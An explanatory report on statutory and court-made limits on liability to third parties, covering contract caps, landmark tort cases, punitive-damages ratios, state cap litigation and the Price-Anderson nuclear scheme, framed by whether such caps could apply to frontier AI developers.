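# Statutory caps on liability to third parties, and whether they could suit AI developers

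## What is a liability cap, and whom does it bind?

A statutory liability cap is a limit, set by legislation, on the damages a firm must pay when its product or activity causes harm. The US Congress has granted caps or related protections to nuclear plant operators, airlines after the September 11 attacks, makers of vaccines and guns, and people who donate food. The question of whether to cap liability also arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a failure in one of their systems could injure people who never used it. Such people are third parties, meaning that they have no contract with the firm whose product or activity harms them.

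### The claim that a cap limits

A third party's claim against the firm comes under tort law, which covers civil claims for harm outside contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists the purposes of tort law as compensating people for injuries, deterring conduct that may cause harm, and punishing wrongdoers. Tort law in the US is largely state law. Judges developed most of it case by case, although legislatures have increasingly added statutes.

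The most familiar tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. If a driver looking at a phone hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a recognised injury. Each of these elements restricts who can win. Courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue, and they typically hold a defendant responsible only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated.

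Under strict liability, a firm must pay for harm it causes even if it took every sensible precaution. The leading example is product liability, which makes commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. The injured person must still show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have defended the rule partly by reasoning that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than an injured individual can. The rule also protects people other than the buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines the field as covering injury to "a buyer or third party".

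A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, money to make up for the loss. Someone whose negligence destroys $3,000 of property owes the owner $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering, which are hard to price. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. A legislature can cap any of these amounts separately, or cap the total.

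### Why a contract cannot do the job

Firms routinely limit what they owe their own customers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap the company's total liability under the agreement at what the user paid in the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use the same formula with six months of fees. For a subscriber who pays $20 a month, the cap is $240 under OpenAI's terms and $120 under Anthropic's.

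Such clauses have limits even between seller and buyer. American states have enacted versions of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales. One such version, New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, lets the parties agree that a buyer of faulty goods gets only a refund, a repair or a replacement. Under Hawaii's version, Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §490:2-719*, if consumer goods injure a person, a clause limiting damages for the consequences is presumptively unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Both AI companies therefore apply their caps only as far as the law allows.

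The clause does not bind a bystander, because the bystander never agreed to it. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this point as obvious in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). An employee had agreed to settle disputes with the employer through private arbitration, and the employer wanted that agreement to restrict a federal agency that sued over the employee's treatment. The agency had not signed the agreement, and the Court wrote that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty".

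That case concerned arbitration. The New York Court of Appeals' *Velez v. Craine Clark Lumber Corp* (1973) applied the same idea to an injury. A building contractor ordered planks by telephone, and the lumber company delivered about 200 of them with an invoice that disclaimed, in its smallest type, any promise about their quality. One plank had a large area of rot. It broke, and two workers who were using it as scaffolding were hurt. The court was willing to assume that the disclaimer met the code's rules on print and wording. It still refused to apply it to the workers, who were "complete strangers to the contract" and who, on the evidence, had never seen the invoice. Barring special circumstances, it held, a buyer and a seller cannot agree between themselves to shrink the seller's strict liability to an innocent user or bystander. (The workers did not collect straight away. The court ordered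 a new trial because the jury had received faulty instructions about the workers' own duty to take care.)

But a contract can shift the cost of a stranger's claim. OpenAI's terms require business customers to reimburse (indemnify) the company for third-party claims that arise from their use of its services, and Anthropic's consumer terms place a similar obligation on individuals. If a bystander wins $5 million from the developer, the developer may then try to recover that amount from its customer. The indemnity doesn't reduce the bystander's claim, and the developer still owes all of it even if the customer has no money.

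So only public law can reduce what the bystander may claim. A court can do this by ruling that the firm owed the bystander no duty or that the harm was too remote, and a legislature can do it by statute. Tort law in the United States belongs mostly to the states, but *Federal Tort Reform Legislation* (Cohen and Burrows, 2008) concluded that Congress also has authority to enact tort reform. Congress must base each such law on one of its constitutional powers, usually its power over interstate commerce.

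### The forms a limit takes

Legislators have limited claims in at least seven ways, so a "cap" is not always a single number. Most of the examples below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020), a catalogue of federal statutes.

- A ceiling per incident limits the total bill for one accident, however many people it hurts. The US nuclear industry's liability for a single accident at a large reactor stops at about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).
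- A ceiling per victim limits what each person or family can receive. The federal vaccine-injury fund pays $250,000 for a death, by the summary on the policy site PolicyRisk.
- A ceiling on one kind of damages leaves the other kinds alone. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits what some volunteers owe for noneconomic losses.
- A time limit ends the claim after a set period. A petition to the vaccine fund over an injury must arrive within three years of the first symptom.
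- A compliance defence protects a firm that met a regulator's requirements. A close relative is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which gives sellers of certain anti-terrorism technologies a rebuttable presumption that they can use a defence meant for contractors who built what the government approved.
- A compensation fund takes the place of lawsuits, wholly or at first. People with certain vaccine injuries must petition the fund and await a ruling before they can sue.
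- Immunity bars the claim altogether, which makes it a cap of zero. Under a Texas statute, the Texas Legislature protects sellers of common products that everyone knows to be unsafe, among them alcohol, tobacco, butter and oysters.

Statutes often combine several of these, and a cap's other terms can matter as much as its amount. Legislators may exempt gross negligence or wilful misconduct from the limit, so that a claimant who proves it can recover in full, which lawyers call breaking the cap. They may also make a cap conditional, so that it protects a firm or person only after they do something specified. A 2005 federal law, for example, protects gun owners from some claims if they secure their weapons with a storage or safety device.

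Another choice is whom the victim sues. Channelling directs every claim, or its cost, to one party, usually the operator of the dangerous activity. In 1976 Congress channelled claims over the swine flu vaccine to the federal government. People injured by the vaccine had to seek compensation from the United States, which could in some circumstances recover the money from a manufacturer.

### Who bears the loss above the ceiling

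Suppose a product does $10 billion of harm to third parties and its maker is liable for all of it, but a statute caps the maker's liability at $1 billion. The maker pays $1 billion. If the victims share it in proportion to their losses, each receives a tenth of what they lost.

Without a backstop, the remaining $9 billion of harm falls on the victims and whoever already covers part of their losses, such as health and property insurers, employers and public hospitals. A backstop is a promise, usually by the state, to pay losses above a stated level. If the state promises to pay everything above $1 billion, taxpayers bear the $9 billion. If it promises to pay only the next $3 billion, taxpayers bear that much and victims bear the other $6 billion.

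Even without the statute, victims might not collect $10 billion. A company can pay only what its assets and insurance will cover, and its shareholders do not ordinarily owe the rest, so the company is judgment-proof for any amount beyond that. How much the cap costs victims therefore depends heavily on how rich the maker is, as the figures below show for three imaginary makers.

| What the maker can pay | Victims receive with no cap | Victims receive with a $1 billion cap and no backstop | Victims receive with the cap and a full backstop above it |
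|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |

In symbols, if *H* is the harm, *A* what the maker can pay and *C* the cap, victims receive the smaller of *H* and *A* without a cap, and the smallest of *H*, *A* and *C* with one. The cap takes nothing from victims of the poorest maker, $3 billion from victims of the middling one, and $9 billion from victims of the richest. (The figures flatter bankruptcy. In a real one, legal costs and secured lenders usually come out of the pot before injured strangers do.)

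In the top row, even a full backstop leaves victims $0.5 billion short, because the state pays only for losses above $1 billion and the maker cannot pay that much. Compulsory insurance would close the gap. If the same statute required the maker to carry $1 billion of cover, its victims would receive $1 billion even without a backstop, twice what they would get with no statute. American nuclear law combines a cap with an insurance requirement in roughly this way.

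A backstop can also be much less than a promise to pay. If damages from an accident at a large American reactor exceed the ceiling, Congress has undertaken only to decide whether victims need further relief, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The statute names no source for the money.

### The stated reasons for limits, and the objections

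Legislators and the industries that lobby them give four main reasons for limiting liability. One is that an insurer can cover a very large loss only if the loss has a maximum, and a firm that cannot buy insurance may decline to take the risk. In 1976 vaccine manufacturers and their insurers would not join the swine flu campaign without protection from lawsuits, and Congress wrote that it was "necessary to protect" those who made and gave the vaccine. Nuclear law makes the link explicit by setting the cap at the most insurance available to the industry.

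A related aim is to keep an industry alive or get it started. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) lists developing the nuclear industry as one of two purposes of the 1957 act that capped nuclear liability, and the industry still regards the cap as a precondition for building any new American reactor. With vaccines, the worry was about losing existing suppliers. *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, recounts that lawsuits in the 1980s threatened the availability and price of vaccines and the development of new ones. A 1998 law protects suppliers of raw materials for medical implants on similar grounds. Senator Mike Crapo, a supporter of the gun industry's liability shield, said in a statement from his office, "Litigious activists should not be allowed to bankrupt lawful businesses."

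Third, lawsuits are slow and their results uncertain, so a smaller sum that is prompt and certain may be worth more to an injured person than a larger one that may never come. According to ACUS's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (1991), a recommendation from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, Congress intended the vaccine fund to pay "quickly, fairly, and efficiently". Supporters of the nuclear scheme likewise argue that it guarantees a source of money that an ordinary lawsuit might not.

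Finally, firms that sell nationwide want uniform rules. An earlier Congressional Research Service overview reported that manufacturers and their insurers have asked Congress to replace the fifty state product liability laws with one federal law. They also argue that many judgments against them are excessive, but that is a separate complaint, since a single national rule could be generous or harsh to victims. A federal limit can also leave some state law in place. Congress broadly displaced conflicting state rules when it protected makers of emergency medical products, but its 2020 protection for volunteer health workers in the COVID-19 emergency preserved any state law that gave those workers more protection.

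Opponents mainly object that a cap can leave injured people without compensation and weaken a firm's legal incentive to take care. Consumer advocates make both points when they argue that strong product liability law is necessary. Critics of the cap on nuclear liability also argue that an industry receives a subsidy when it does not pay the full cost of its worst accidents, and that this subsidy makes its electricity look cheaper relative to other sources than it really is.

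## How have courts limited claims by people outside the contract?

Long before legislatures set dollar caps on liability, courts limited what firms owed to third parties by restricting who could sue. In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by careless work under a contract could usually sue only if they were a party to that contract, a requirement called privity. American courts later abandoned privity for injuries from dangerous products, but they kept other limits where they feared that one mistake could produce more claims than a business could pay.

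### How bystanders won the right to sue

The best-known statement of the privity rule is in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), decided by England's Court of Exchequer. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it safe. Other contractors, who supplied the horses and coachmen, hired Winterbottom to drive it. The coach broke down because of hidden defects, throwing Winterbottom from his seat and laming him for life. He had no contract with Wright, so the judges rejected his claim without deciding whether Wright had been careless.

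The judges mainly worried that such claims would have no clear limit. Lord Abinger, who presided, predicted "an infinity of actions", because if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by injured when a coach overturned. He also thought it unfair that a supplier who had satisfied his customer and settled his accounts might have to reopen them for a stranger. None of the judges estimated how many claims there would be. Winterbottom's lawyer pointed out that nobody could sue the Postmaster-General either, and Lord Abinger accepted that the driver might have no remedy. Another judge, Baron Alderson, replied that Winterbottom could have avoided the hardship by making himself a party to the contract, though a hired coachman probably could not have negotiated terms with the Post Office.

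New York's judges made exceptions, first letting a customer who had bought mislabelled poison from a druggist sue the company that had labelled it. They later extended the idea to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) drew a general rule from these cases. Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. One of the car's wooden wheels crumbled at eight miles an hour, and the car collapsed, injuring MacPherson. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not inspected it.

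Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. Cardozo answered that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. He held that a manufacturer must take care, whatever its contracts provide, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. The danger had to be probable, not merely possible. Cardozo left open whether a victim could sue the maker of a component, such as the wheel.

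MacPherson was using the car, and he had to prove that Buick was careless. Fifty-three years later, California's highest court let bystanders, including people in other cars, claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, Justice Peters (1969) described how Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler station wagon when a witness behind her saw heavy sparks beneath it. The car swung from side to side, crossed the road and hit Anna Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose, and that neither normal wear nor anything the driver did would cause that within 2,700 miles. The trial judge had ended the case before the jury could consider it.

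The court reversed that ruling and held that Waters could rely on strict liability against the manufacturer and the dealer. Peters reasoned that a bystander needs more protection than a buyer, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker and an oncoming driver cannot. The court also held that the lack of a promise to the bystander was no defence, because strict liability does not rest on promises. Courts in Michigan and Connecticut had already reached the same result, and New York's highest court followed in 1973. Waters still had to prove the defect to a jury before recovering any damages.

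### Where judges stopped

Cardozo had allowed a claim by someone outside the contract in *MacPherson*, but he rejected one in *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co* (1928). The Rensselaer Water Company had agreed to supply the city's hydrants for $42.50 a year each. A building caught fire, and the flames spread to a neighbouring warehouse owned by the H.R. Moch Company. According to the complaint, the water company knew of the fire but failed to provide enough pressure to stop it. Cardozo assumed that these allegations were true and still dismissed the claim.

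Cardozo distinguished causing harm from failing to prevent it. Buick had "launched a force or instrument of harm", while the water company had at most withheld a benefit. An omission can still count as causing harm. For example, a surgeon who forgets to sterilise the instruments is liable, because the surgeon created the danger by operating. Cardozo also compared the price with the risk, reasoning that a company charging $42.50 a hydrant was unlikely to have agreed to pay for the damage "though the whole city is laid low". He left open whether a company would be liable if it acted maliciously, or with reckless indifference to consequences it had foreseen.

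Moch's warehouse and its contents burned, and Moch could recover nothing from the water company. It had no claim against the city either, because New York cities had no legal duty to protect their inhabitants from fire. Unless Moch had insurance or could sue whoever started the fire, it bore the whole loss. Such a suit was doubtful, because New York law then made a person who carelessly started a fire liable only to the owner of the first building.

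Three years later, Cardozo's court considered a loss that came entirely from relying on an incorrect balance sheet. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had added $706,843.07 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the auditors had not checked the entry against the underlying records. They had supplied 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show it to lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on a copy and made Stern a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32 for the auditors' negligence.

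Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, agreed that a jury could find the audit careless but overturned the award. If auditors owed a duty of care to everyone who read their work, he wrote, a single slip could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the audit with an earlier case in which a bean seller had asked public weighers to certify a shipment and give the buyer a copy. The weighers owed that buyer a duty because they knew exactly who would rely on the certificate and for which purchase. Touche's auditors knew only that some lender might rely on their certificate.

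Cardozo did order a new trial on Ultramares's fraud claim. He held that carelessness could be gross enough for a jury to infer that the auditors had not honestly believed what they certified. The limit therefore protected auditors who made honest mistakes, but not those who pretended to knowledge they lacked. A court applying Massachusetts law later quoted his warning when it refused to protect every reasonably foreseeable reader of an inaccurate audit, in an opinion excerpted in Harvard University's *Economic Harm*.

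Ultramares had lost only money, a kind of loss covered by the economic-loss rule. In its relevant form, the rule generally prevents people from recovering in negligence for financial losses that do not result from injury to their own bodies or property. The classic American case concerned a ship, the *Bjornefjord*, whose owners had hired it out but kept possession. While it was in dock for routine maintenance, the dry dock company negligently damaged the propeller. The ship was out of use from 1 to 15 August 1917, and the hirers sued for the loss of its use during that time.

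Two lower courts allowed the claim by the ship's hirers, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them. Justice Holmes (1927), in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, held that a person who damages someone's property is not liable to another person merely because the owner had a contract with that other person that the wrongdoer did not know about. The damaged propeller belonged to the ship's owners, so only they could sue over it, and they had already settled with the dock. The hirers suggested that the owners could have recovered the full value of the lost use and passed on a share, but Holmes replied that the dock need not pay for a loss that nobody had a right to claim.

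This rule gives judges a clear boundary. If a factory explodes and breaks a shop's windows, the shop can claim for the glass and for the trade it lost during repairs. An undamaged shop next door that loses as much trade because the police have closed the street usually cannot claim anything. New York's courts used similar reasoning to reject claims by hourly workers at a car plant who lost a day's pay when an explosion cut off the plant's electricity. The drawback is that a firm can cause real losses, sometimes far larger than the physical damage, and pay nothing towards them.

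Courts' limits can also exclude people who were physically injured. On 13 July 1977 a failure in Consolidated Edison's power system blacked out most of New York City for about 25 hours. Julius Strauss, who was 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day he went to the basement for water and was hurt when he fell on the dark, defective stairs. Strauss had a contract with Con Edison for the electricity in his apartment, but his landlord had the contract for the electricity on the stairs.

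An earlier jury had found Con Edison grossly negligent over the blackout. After lightning struck the system, an employee had failed to follow instructions to reduce the load, and the company's staffing decisions were also at fault. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, Judge Kaye (1985) accepted that Strauss's fall may have been foreseeable and that the lack of a contract did not automatically defeat his claim. But she held, for a five-to-two majority, that the company owed him no duty on the stairs. She reasoned that if tenants could sue, so could their guests, people making deliveries, shoppers and office workers, and that the court had a responsibility to put "controllable limits on liability". Customers could still sue, but the court did not decide whether a customer's husband or wife could.

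Judge Meyer objected in dissent that the majority had no evidence for this. It had refused to hold a hearing on how large the claims would be and had assumed that they would be crushing. Meyer wanted Con Edison to prove it, because the company might be able to spread the cost over millions of people by raising its rates or cutting its shareholders' return, with the regulator's approval. Without such proof, he argued, a company's responsibility would shrink as the number of people it injured grew. That is a serious objection to any limit that courts justify by the scale of a disaster. The majority replied that the effect of a citywide blackout was obvious and that no rational boundary existed beyond the contract.

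Strauss could continue to sue his landlord over the stairs. Other tenants lost money that juries had awarded them. In the New York Appellate Division's *Longo v. New York City Educational Construction Fund*, a man who had fallen in his building on the night of the blackout lost the $78,138.27 judgment he had won against Con Edison. The New York Appellate Division (1986) also upheld a decision to set aside a $35,700 verdict for another tenant. Courts still apply the rule. New York Appellate Digest's *Electricity-Supplier (Con Edison) Did Not Owe a Duty of Care* (2015) reports that an appeal court applied it to a resident of a cooperative who fell in a common area during a power cut.

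A limit on who may sue distributes compensation differently from a dollar cap. If a blackout injured 1,000 customers and 9,000 other people, and each suffered $50,000 of harm, a rule like the one in *Strauss* would let the customers recover $50 million in total and the others nothing from the utility. If a legislature instead capped total liability at $50 million and told courts to share it equally, each of the 10,000 people would receive $5,000, and the utility would pay the same amount. Judges deciding whether a duty exists can allow or refuse a person's claim, but they cannot easily divide a limited fund among everyone who was hurt.

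### Limits on punishment

Courts have, however, set numerical guidelines for punitive damages. The main constitutional case began with a car crash in Utah. While overtaking six vans, Curtis Campbell forced an oncoming driver, Todd Ospital, off the road. Ospital lost control, hit a car driven by Robert Slusher, and died. Slusher was permanently disabled. Campbell's insurer, State Farm, refused to settle the two claims for the $50,000 policy limit and assured the Campbells that their assets were safe. After losing at trial, it told them to put their house up for sale to pay the rest of a $185,849 judgment.

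State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells still sued it for bad faith and fraud. They had promised 90% of anything they won to the crash victims, Slusher and Ospital's estate. A jury awarded $2.6 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced these to $1 million and $25 million, but the Utah Supreme Court restored the $145 million.

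The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that award by six votes to three in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which appears in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*. The Constitution forbids a state to take property without due process of law, and the Court held that a grossly excessive award does so. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punishment compares with the harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. The Court declined to set a maximum ratio, but it said that few awards much above nine dollars of punishment for each dollar of compensation would be constitutional. Where compensation is substantial, the limit might be closer to one to one. The Utah court later set the award at about $9 million.

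The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a case about an oil spill. In 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. The captain, who had a history of alcohol abuse, had left the bridge and entrusted a difficult turn to unlicensed subordinates. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup, according to the Court. Some of the people who sued settled. A jury awarded others $287 million in compensation and ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeal court halved to $2.5 billion.

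By five votes to three, the justices cut the punitive award from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, the amount at which the courts had set compensatory damages. The larger award was about five times compensation, which was within the single-digit ratios that *State Farm* had suggested. The justices could go lower because this was a maritime case, and federal judges make much of maritime law. The ABA Journal's *Will Court's 1-1 Ratio in Maritime Case Have Broad Punitives Impact?* noted that Justice David Souter, who wrote the decision, had stressed this difference. The one-to-one ratio was therefore not a constitutional rule for every state. But Fortune (2008) pointed to Souter's last footnote, where he suggested that the constitutional limit in this case "may well be 1:1".

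Limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages also magnify the effect of the rules on who may sue. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm, but $9 billion of it is financial loss to people who suffer no injury or property damage. If the economic-loss rule excludes them, compensation stops at $1 billion, and a one-to-one ratio limits the total to $2 billion, a fifth of the harm. Courts cannot easily make up the difference through punishment, because *State Farm* forbids them to punish a defendant for other people's hypothetical claims. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, criticises this focus on proportion. She argues that courts and scholars have overlooked that punitive damages can also make a firm bear the cost of widespread harm it has caused.

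### When judges reject a legislature's cap

When a legislature sets the limit, courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the federal cap on nuclear liability in 1978, in *Duke Power*. Some state courts have struck down caps passed by their own legislatures, relying on further protections in their state constitutions. Those protections cannot defeat a cap enacted by Congress, because a state constitution cannot override a valid federal statute.

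Illinois courts have repeatedly rejected caps. In 1995 the state legislature limited noneconomic damages to $500,000 per plaintiff in most injury cases. That July, Vernon Best was moving hot steel with a forklift when its mast collapsed and hydraulic fluid caught fire. He suffered burns over about 40% of his body and broke both heels jumping clear. Best sued the forklift's manufacturer, with which he had no contract, and challenged the cap.

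In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the state's $500,000 cap on damages for pain and other non-economic harm. The state constitution forbids special legislation, meaning laws that arbitrarily favour a particular group, and the court found that the cap favoured defendants who caused the gravest injuries. Under the cap, a firm that causes $400,000 of pain pays for all of it, while a firm that causes $2 million of pain pays for a quarter. The court also found that the cap violated the separation of powers. Judges could already reduce an excessive verdict after looking at the evidence in the case, and the legislature had in effect ordered the same reduction in every case, whatever the evidence. The court struck down the whole 1995 law because it considered the cap and other central provisions inseparable from the rest.

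In 2005 the legislature tried again with a narrower law, which capped noneconomic damages only in medical malpractice cases, at $500,000 against a doctor and $1 million against a hospital. The family of Abigaile Lebron, a child born with severe brain injuries, challenged it. In *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down this cap too, relying on the separation of powers alone. The narrower scope and the higher limit for hospitals did not change the result, because the legislature was still reducing verdicts without regard to the facts of each case.

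Ohio's highest court took the opposite view in *Arbino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2007). Melisa Arbino said that a contraceptive patch had given her blood clots. Ohio law limited noneconomic damages to $250,000 or three times the plaintiff's economic loss, whichever was greater, with a maximum of $350,000 per plaintiff and $500,000 per occurrence. The court held that the cap left the jury's role intact, because jurors still decided how much harm the plaintiff had suffered before the judge applied the limit. It also rejected the separation-of-powers argument that had succeeded in Illinois.

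The Ohio legislature exempted some of the worst injuries from the cap, including the loss of a limb and permanent physical injuries that leave people unable to care for themselves. The exemption helped the law survive, because the Ohio Supreme Court had struck down an earlier cap that fell hardest on the most severely injured. But the exemption did not cover psychological harm. In *Brandt v. Pompa* (2022), a jury awarded $20 million to a woman for sexual abuse she suffered as a child, and the cap cut the award to $250,000. The court held that the cap was unconstitutional as applied to her but left it in force for other cases.

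## How do the nuclear and space-launch schemes divide a very large loss?

The state caps that courts considered in Illinois and Ohio limited what each injured person could receive. For nuclear power and commercial space launches, Congress has instead decided who pays each part of the total bill for an accident. The nuclear scheme, created by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, caps the industry's liability at a fixed sum, and several proposals for AI developers borrow from it. The launch scheme has no such cap, so the launch company owes whatever remains after the government has paid its share.

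### From a government promise to an industry pool

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and run nuclear reactors. Three years later the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case accident could cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 radiation injuries and $7 billion of property damage, according to the 1978 commentary *Judges as Statesmen* in Environmental Law Reporter. The estimate was for a reactor much smaller than those the industry later built. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million per plant, and companies would not go ahead on those terms.

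Congress added up to $500 million of federal money to the $60 million of insurance and capped liability at the total, $560 million. That was 8% of the property damage in the commission's estimate. Legislators hoped the industry would need the limit for only ten years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly. The latest extension, in 2024, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bring new reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065. Reactors already in the scheme stay covered as long as they operate.

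The biggest change came in 1975, when Congress began to replace the federal money with money from the industry. It made the owner of every large reactor promise up to $5 million towards the cost of an accident at any of them. By 1978 these promises would have supplied $315 million of the $560 million, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million. The government's share shrank as the commission licensed more reactors, and it disappeared in November 1982 with the 80th large reactor, according to a draft report to Congress that the commission's chairman approved (Hanson, 2021, *SECY-21-0072*). The ceiling has risen since then because the industry's promises have grown.

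### Dividing a $20 billion loss

Suppose an accident at one large reactor does $20 billion of harm to the public. Under the current rules, the loss divides like this:

| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $0.50 billion | The private insurers of the damaged plant |
| Next $15.01 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158.0 million per reactor |
| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
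| Last $3.74 billion | Victims, unless Congress votes for further relief |

The first three rows add up to the cap of about $16.3 billion, which is $500 million + (95 × $158.026 million × 1.05).

The statute requires each plant to carry as much private insurance as the market will sell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* raised the required amount from $450 million to $500 million. Premiums are low, averaging about $1.1 million for a single-reactor site in 2025, according to the Commission.

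If the harm exceeds $500 million, the commission bills the owners of every large reactor in the country. The bill is called a retrospective premium because owners pay it only after an accident, so the pool holds no money beforehand. The 95 reactors in the pool are the 94 that operate and a closed one at San Onofre in California, whose owner still participates. The 5% surcharge applies only if a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance and the ordinary premiums.

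The cap changes with inflation and the number of reactors. In its latest five-yearly adjustment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) raised the maximum premium from $131.1 million to $158.0 million per reactor. Closures lower the cap, and owners permanently shut thirteen reactors between 2013 and April 2022. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports plans to restart three closed reactors. At current rates, each reactor added to the pool raises the cap by about $166 million.

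Victims would receive the money over several years, because an owner need pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The pool would therefore produce about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the $15.01 billion in ordinary premiums would take seven annual payments. If each payment arrived at the end of a year and the interest rate were 5%, the payments would be worth about $12.6 billion on the day of the accident. The Congressional Research Service notes that the yearly limit protects reactor owners from a sudden burden but could slow compensation.

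The U.S. Code (2018) lets the commission avoid the delay by asking Congress for an advance, which is repaid with interest from later premiums. But the advance requires either a vote in Congress or borrowing that Congress has approved.

Some owners might also fail to pay. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion over the years after an accident. A witness told the U.S. Senate in 2002 that a serious accident might lead to shutdowns across the industry, leaving an owner of many reactors without the revenue to meet its bill. The U.S. Code also lets the commission reduce a multi-plant owner's yearly payment if the full amount would cause undue hardship to the company or its customers. The pool is therefore weakest after a serious accident that casts doubt on a whole class of reactors.

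### Whom victims can sue, and what they must prove

Since 1966 the Act has required reactor owners to give up several defences after a severe release of radiation. An owner cannot argue that it took reasonable care, that the victim was careless or accepted the risk, or that the victim sued too late under a state's time limit. *Senate Report 108-218* presents the cap as what owners get in exchange. Victims must still prove that the radiation caused their injury, which can be difficult for a cancer that appears decades later and has other possible causes.

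Most nuclear liability treaties let a victim sue only the plant's operator. The American Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, leaves state tort law in place and covers anyone who turns out to be liable, according to a 2023 Department of Energy report to Congress. If a faulty valve caused an accident, a victim could sue the valve's manufacturer, but the plant's insurance and the industry pool would pay the judgment. Suppliers benefit greatly, since a small valve company could not insure itself against a meltdown.

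American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so victims cannot claim on their own insurance. If a company caused a fire or a chemical leak and did not pay for all the damage, a homeowner's insurer would normally cover part of the rest. After a nuclear accident, only the government could help a homeowner whose claim exceeded the available money.

The government still pays directly in two parts of the scheme. For reactors below 100 megawatts, private insurance covers at most $74 million and federal money covers the rest, up to the old limit of $560 million. For contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, the government covers the whole liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The department can still fine those contractors for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations.

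In 1975, Congress promised to review any accident with losses above the cap and take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. In 1988, it strengthened the wording, making "full and prompt compensation" for all claims the goal and setting out how officials should draw up a compensation plan. Congress would still have to approve the plan.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

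The only large test of the American scheme was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, and its cost did not come near the cap. Insurance money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any money they didn't spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

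Lawsuits lasted until 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses, according to the draft that Hanson approved. Expenses were therefore about 41% of the total, even in a scheme designed to make claims easier. No American accident has yet required the industry pool. The record supports the claim that the scheme can pay modest losses quickly, but it does not show whether 95 owners would pay $15 billion.

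Japan had no cap on nuclear liability when three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant released radiation after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed compensation without victims having to prove fault. Japanese law had required it to arrange only ¥120 billion of financial security for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. TEPCO could not have met the claims alone, so the government created a public body to supply the money, took control of the company in 2012, and required TEPCO and other nuclear operators to make repayments over many years. By 2023 TEPCO had paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over eighty times the security it had arranged.

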